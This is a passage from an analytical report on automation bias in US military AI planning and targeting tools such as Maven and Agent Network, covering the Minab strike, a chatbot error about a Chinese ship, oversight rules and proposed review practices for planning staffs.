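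The same officials listed other causes that could have produced the strike without any automation bias. The administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. A staff working without Maven, but with the same database and deadline, might also have struck the school. To estimate Maven's effect, investigators would need to compare targets that staff prepared with and without it.

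Knowing what users expected of the software is more useful to a designer than the label "overreliance", which Layton and colleagues also found too shallow. According to the Los Angeles Times, Palantir says that it is not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing indicates its software failed. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. So some users apparently relied on a check that Palantir did not think it was providing, and a sentence on the screen could have corrected that expectation.

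A person familiar with the work said Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and that it had already caught some anomalies. This addresses the right kind of error, but it also gives staff more reason to stop checking targets themselves. In a hypothetical case, 10 of 1,000 proposed targets have outdated labels, and staff find half of them. If the new function finds eight and staff stop checking, two get through instead of five. If it finds only three, seven get through. Knowing that the function caught some anomalies isn't enough to tell these cases apart without also knowing how many it missed.

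### The unpublished investigation

Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March, led by a general from outside Centcom, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months. A month later, people familiar with the discussions said Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it back at least until after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon's official position was that the investigation was ongoing.

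Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would require the Pentagon to release the report, and the House version would require it within 30 days of the report's completion, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. As of 4 December 2026, there was no sign in the news that the Pentagon had released it. Until it does, the account of over-reliance on Maven depends on unnamed officials whom the public cannot question.

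### A false report about a Chinese ship

Another incident from the same war gives clearer evidence of someone accepting an AI mistake, although nobody has linked it to Maven. *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, in The Maritime Executive, summarises an account from CNN's sources. An intelligence analyst asked a chatbot about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and it wrongly identified the cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst missed the error, used AI again to format the result as an ordinary intelligence report, and sent it up the chain of command.

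Commanders prepared to board the ship. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, found that AI had produced its contents, and stopped the operation.

The analyst made a commission error, but nobody can say whether automation bias caused it without knowing how much he or she checked. The commanders made a different kind of mistake. They trusted an analyst whose report looked like any other, so training them to be wary of AI would not have helped, though a label showing which claims came from a chatbot might have. The same applies to a planning staff, where one officer's AI-written estimate of the enemy can enter everyone else's plans as fact, with nothing to show that AI wrote it.

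CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before and the armed forces had no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets. In September, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to examine both this incident and Minab. They also wanted to know about any serious AI-enabled targeting failures that the government had not disclosed, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). The senators relied on press reports for both cases, so their letter does not independently confirm either.

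### Agent Network: options within seconds

The Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026, during this dispute over speed. The official announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes software agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". (DOW stands for Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) Stanley's office runs the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply technology.

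Perez, a reporter for the news site MeriTalk, writes that the agents will also recommend courses of action, starting with military decision-making and "predictive targeting". Unlike COA-GPT, which needs a person to describe a mission, an agent that monitors the data feeds can start the process itself, so a commander may see a finished option before knowing that there is a problem. The airline pilots who were given a route without asking for one were in much the same position.

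The Pentagon says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This leaves approval with commanders, but the agents still choose which of many thousands of reports become options. The Pentagon promises that the options will be clearly presented, but its announcement does not say whether commanders will see the evidence, the uncertainty or the alternatives that the agents discarded.

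It also promises rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight throughout development, but gives no results, pass marks or dates. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports doubts from an outsider, Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. He has argued that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so it will make things up when a task needs more. His argument is strongest for a model working alone, because an agent can avoid part of the problem by passing a calculation to other software, such as a route optimiser.

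Many Pentagon offices now let people build their own agents. A defence intelligence official with no direct role in Agent Network said that tracking how each agent performs is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. Testing the agents that the Pentagon launched in June would provide little information about one that a staff officer built in August.

*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October bill that would direct the defence secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Contractors can report faults in their models, but Congress would have to get evidence of over-trust from the commands, which know what their officers did with the output.

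### Thunderforge and the 36 per cent

Thunderforge is closer to the staff planning described at the start. It is a project of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, and it supports planning at the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. The contractor Scale AI claims that AI agents cut the time for strategic and operational planning by 36 per cent.

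Scale AI's advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* offers an e-book in return for the reader's contact details. It does not explain how the company measured the time saved, on how many plans, or against what baseline. The figure is modest compared with promises of options within seconds. If it covers the whole planning process, including the hours people spend arguing over a plan, a 100-hour job would take 64 hours. A staff could save the same 36 hours by skipping most of its war game, so the figure is of little use without a measure of plan quality. The advertisement also promises that staffs can test more courses of action, which would be a benefit if the extra plans differ from one another.

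### Records that would reveal automation bias

Software like this can log a great deal about its users. Five kinds of record would help to show whether they over-trust it.

| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The options on the screen, their order, and those the software removed | Whether users simply take the first option, and what they never saw |
| The user's own judgement before the advice appeared | Whether the advice changed it |
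| Rejection rates for options later found to be good or bad | Whether review separates the two |
| Time spent on each option, and which evidence the user opened | Whether there was a review at all |
| What happened afterwards | Which accepted options were wrong |

The Pentagon does not appear to have published any of these for Maven, Agent Network or Thunderforge. The closest thing is the anonymous remark that the time needed to prepare a target list fell from hours to minutes.

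Some of the records should exist, because the National Archives tells agencies to keep records of their AI use and its results if they rely on them in decisions, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. It is less clear whether this covers options that a commander rejected or nobody opened, and a log without those would make it look as if users always accepted the system's options. Secrecy is a fair reason not to publish individual targets, but totals and percentages would reveal much less.

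Outcomes are the hardest thing to evaluate, because a rejected option has none. Counting only recorded harm would therefore push commands towards rejecting more of everything. Evaluators can avoid this problem by checking whether rejection rates vary with something that ought to affect the decision, which doesn't require knowing which targets were really wrong. Suppose reviewers reject 4 per cent of proposed targets whose latest image is a month old, and 4 per cent of those whose latest image is five years old. Unless someone has already removed the doubtful old ones, the reviewers are probably ignoring the age of the evidence.

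In the case of Minab, investigators would learn a great deal from a log showing whether anybody opened a recent image of the site after the site entered Maven. If nobody did, they would still have to ask why, because the log would look the same whether an officer had no time to look or trusted the software.

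## Rules and organisational measures for human oversight

Whether an officer opens a recent satellite image before approving a target depends partly on the rules that bind the headquarters and on how it divides the work. Of the four texts on human oversight of AI compared here, which governments have agreed or drafted, only one clearly covers planning tools that do not fire weapons, and it is a declaration without legal force. Most of the protection against automation bias therefore has to come from how armed forces train their people, buy software and run their staffs.

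### Four texts compared

By October 2024, nearly 60 states had endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. In a provision that Kahn and colleagues quote, the states agree that they should train people who "use or approve the use of military AI capabilities" to understand the systems' limits and mitigate the risk of automation bias. That wording covers planning software, but it fits commanders less well, because a commander who signs a plan may never have used the tool and someone else probably approved its use. A state could therefore train every analyst and still leave such commanders unprepared. The commanders who nearly boarded the Chinese ship, for example, did not know that a chatbot had produced the report they were acting on.

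A United Nations group of government experts is negotiating a text on lethal autonomous weapons. The provisional version of May 2025 calls for measures to detect, correct or reduce automation bias as far as possible. This goes further than training, because a force can detect the bias only by measuring how people use a system. But the text is still a draft, and because it is about weapons, it would cover a planning tool only if the tool were part of a weapon.

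The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also requires realistic testing, training, and an interface that makes clear which actions the operator performs and which the system does. It covers only weapon systems, so it does not apply to a tool that only ranks plans. A similar rule for planning tools might have prevented the confusion at Centcom over whether Maven flagged stale intelligence.

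That could change, because on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. Trump's order instead aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version had surfaced by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

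Even under the CSIS proposal, a tool that plans supply routes would stay outside the directive. A targeting tool that leaves the choice to a person might count as semi-autonomous. It would then have to meet the testing and interface rules but would not need the senior officials' approval that most autonomous weapons require.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on their output, especially when a system makes recommendations. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, though a version of a military planning tool that dispatches ambulances could fall under it. An army could still write Article 14's requirements into its contracts, but it would have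 to add a measurable requirement, because an officer can be aware of automation bias and still accept a bad plan.

| Text | Legal force | Scope | What it requires | Covers a planning tool that fires nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Political commitment | Military AI | Training to mitigate automation bias | Yes |
| UN expert group's text, May 2025 | Draft | Lethal autonomous weapons | Measures to detect, correct or reduce automation bias | No, unless it is part of such a weapon |
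| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Binding within the Pentagon | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Human judgement, clear interfaces, training and testing | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding law, phased in | High-risk systems | Design that lets people understand, question and override the system | No, if its use is exclusively military |

Planners must obey the law of war whatever software they use. The UN mission judged the strike on Minab by that law, but the law does not specify how staff should review a list of plans.

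### Principles without enough people to apply them

The Pentagon also has ethical principles for all its AI, and in 2021 it set out six tenets of responsible AI in a memo. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how ten AI projects were applying the tenets, including some tools for tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and not from a department instruction. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so the proportions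 may be different among the rest.

The office that is supposed to help such projects had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy remained incomplete. The council through which Pentagon organisations share advice did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendation to address the staffing, but its officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies.

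The Pentagon has gone further with computer code. Since 8 September 2026, it has required its developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified, get human approval for AI-made changes to safety-critical functions, and record which models and versions they used (MeriTalk, *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). A headquarters could adopt the same three rules for plans. Recording versions would be especially useful with modular software like COA-GPT.

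### Training, design and organisation

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue that a "human in the loop" cannot prevent every accident. That person gives weak protection unless user training, interface design and the organisation all support good judgement. The paper's case studies show how each of these can fail, but not how often.

Tesla's driver-assistance software illustrates the problem with training, because drivers often learn its limits only by using it. In the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts. After a federal investigation, Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 for a software update that added warnings. The update came with no training, and drivers could skip the written summary. When a vendor updates a planning tool, military staffs face a similar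 risk of using it without learning what changed.

Trained users can still fail if the design rests on false assumptions about them. Boeing added stability software to the 737 Max that pilots could override, but did not communicate the change well. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, and on a third that narrowly avoided a crash, the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed when it classified the hazard. A buyer who accepts a planning tool because the commander can always reject its plans makes the same kind of assumption, which needs to be tested.

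Designers also have to decide how firmly a tool should restrict its user. Airbus sets hard limits that pilots cannot exceed, while Boeing warns pilots but lets them override the limits. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita consider either approach workable if the manufacturer applies it consistently. In a planning tool, a hard limit would delete every route over a bridge that is too weak, while a soft limit would show the route with a warning. The hard limit protects a tired officer from choosing such a route, but if the bridge's load figure is wrong, it also removes a good route without anyone noticing.

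Giving people more control does not always make a system safer. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, cites US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy can give that instruction because it knows how well the flight computer performs in this one task, but nobody has comparable knowledge of a tool that plans battles.

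### Patriot and Aegis

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis air-defence systems have very similar modes. In both, the crew can identify aircraft manually or let the system do it. The system can also pick out threats for a person to engage, or fire by itself unless a person stops it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use this similarity to examine how organisations shape people's reliance on them.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because crews have very little time to react to a ballistic missile. Critics found that training relied on rote drills, and the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War had added to the crews' trust. In some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents, however, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed engaging a misidentified target. One researcher concluded that a semi-automatic system with a poorly trained staff is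 "de facto a fully automated system". A planning tool that requires human approval could also become fully automated in practice if its staff are poorly trained.

The US Navy assigns several qualified sailors to identify an aircraft, and they can do it by hand even when the Aegis combat system is in an automatic mode. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had been warned of a possible attack that weekend.

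Kahn and colleagues later described this as a crew rejecting correct output. In the more cautious 2024 account, the crew apparently failed to recognise the information, which is different from distrusting it. A sailor who disbelieves a display needs evidence that it is accurate, whereas one who never takes in what it shows may need a clearer display or a colleague who reads the altitude aloud.

The comparison is also weaker because the Navy manual that Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote as evidence of a preference for human judgement dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, and may reflect lessons from it. In it, the Navy also tells crews who are short of time to assume that an aircraft is hostile if they can't get the correct identification signal, which does little to protect airliners. A few accidents 15 years apart cannot show which service's approach is safer. But the two services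 used nearly the same technology in opposite ways, so an army that buys a planning tool still has to decide how its staffs will use it.

### Five steps for a planning staff

None of the four texts specifies what officers should do when the system shows them ten plans. A headquarters could start with five steps, though some have stronger evidence than others.

| Step | In practice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
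| Name who checks each assumption | The supply officer confirms the fuel, and the intelligence officer checks the age of each enemy sighting | Indirect: people rejected more wrong advice in large mazes when checking was easy |
| Set a minimum review time | No plan goes to the commander until the checks are finished | Mixed: a 30-second wait was one of three designs that together reduced some errors in a civilian task |
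| Plant known errors | Exercise controllers alter some plans and remove good options from some lists | Strong as a way to measure detection, untested as a way to improve it on planning staffs |
| Log rejections | The officer records the rejected plan and the reason | No direct evidence that a log improves decisions |
| Rehearse without the tool | The staff regularly makes a full plan by hand | Observational: Army observers find that practised staffs plan better |

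If no one is named to check a plan, everyone may assume that a colleague or the software has already checked it. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes how a reviewer can treat the absence of a flag from a system as evidence that nothing is wrong. Checkers therefore need to examine both the assumptions that the tool flagged and those that it did not.

The minimum review time should be based on how long the required checks take, or officers may simply wait for it to pass. If a plan rests on six assumptions, three officers check two each, and every check takes five minutes, the review takes ten minutes and the team can handle six plans an hour. The same calculation also shows when a workload is impossible. At ten minutes each, 1,000 targets need about 167 hours of team time, or seven teams working around the clock for a day. A headquarters with two teams would have to start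 earlier, shorten the list or acknowledge that most of the targets will not be reviewed.

Planted errors would show commanders what share of bad plans their staff catches, which they currently don't know. A handful of planted errors is too few for a precise estimate. If a staff catches eight out of ten, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent, using a 95 per cent interval. If it catches 40 out of 50, the range narrows to between 66 and 90 per cent. The controllers also have to count how many sound plans the staff rejects.

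Planting errors might also keep officers alert. If a tool is wrong three times in 100 and controllers add five bad plans for every 100 it produces, officers see a bad plan about once in 13 instead of once in 33. The idea is plausible because, in one Australian experiment, explanations helped people reject bad advice only when they knew the tool was less reliable. Controllers should plant errors only in exercises, since one that slipped into a live plan could kill someone. Officers who know they are in an exercise will probably look harder than usual, so the results are likely to overstate how well they catch errors in live planning.

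A log of rejected plans can do harm if commanders treat each rejection as a delay, because officers will then reject fewer plans. The log is useful mainly because it records why officers rejected plans. For example, if four officers reject plans because of the same outdated bridge survey, someone can correct the survey.

In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) propose related measures, including accountable records of a commander's reasoning and a fallback that works without computers. They also write that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when these are wrong. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice far less often than that. The rate varies by task, so a headquarters has to measure its own.

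Part of the case for rehearsing manual planning comes from aviation. In 2009, ice disrupted the speed readings on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot shut off. The crew stalled the aircraft and it crashed into the Atlantic. Confusing alerts contributed, and the accident raised concern that automation had eroded pilots' skills. A planning staff would likewise need its manual skills most when the network fails. Rehearsals should include false data as well as a network failure, because officers may not notice false data as readily as a blank screen.

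### Smaller staffs

These steps need experienced people, and AI gives armed forces a reason to employ fewer. The commentary in War on the Rocks proposes cutting the headquarters staff who produce information while keeping most of those who coordinate it, challenge it and are accountable for it. A smaller headquarters can disperse more easily and gives off fewer signals for an enemy to detect. Officers who no longer assemble briefings could also spend more time questioning them. This argument is serious because a large staff can be too busy collecting data to think about it.

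The people who produce information often check it too, so replacing them with software can remove a check. An officer compiling fuel figures, for example, may notice that one is impossible. Suppose the people who produce information catch half of all errors, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of the rest. Of every 100 errors, 20 get through. If software replaces the producers and catches none of the errors, 40 get through, and reviewers would have to catch 80 per cent to bring that back to 20. In practice, software will catch some errors, such as a total that doesn't add up, but it may miss others that a person who had visited the depot would recognise.

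An enemy could exploit a small staff by using decoy formations and false signals, without tampering with its software. A small headquarters also suffers more from the loss of a section chief or a network link. Cuts can also affect more than routine work, as they did when Hegseth reduced Centcom's civilian-harm team.

War on the Rocks recommends testing smaller staffs in a pilot headquarters first. A useful trial would give a full staff and a reduced one the same planted errors, then cut the network and time how long each takes to produce a workable plan. If the smaller staff did as well, the command would have good grounds for reducing staff. But the trial would probably use officers who learned to judge plans by writing them for years. To have such officers in ten years, a command may have to keep junior planning posts that the software makes unnecessary today.
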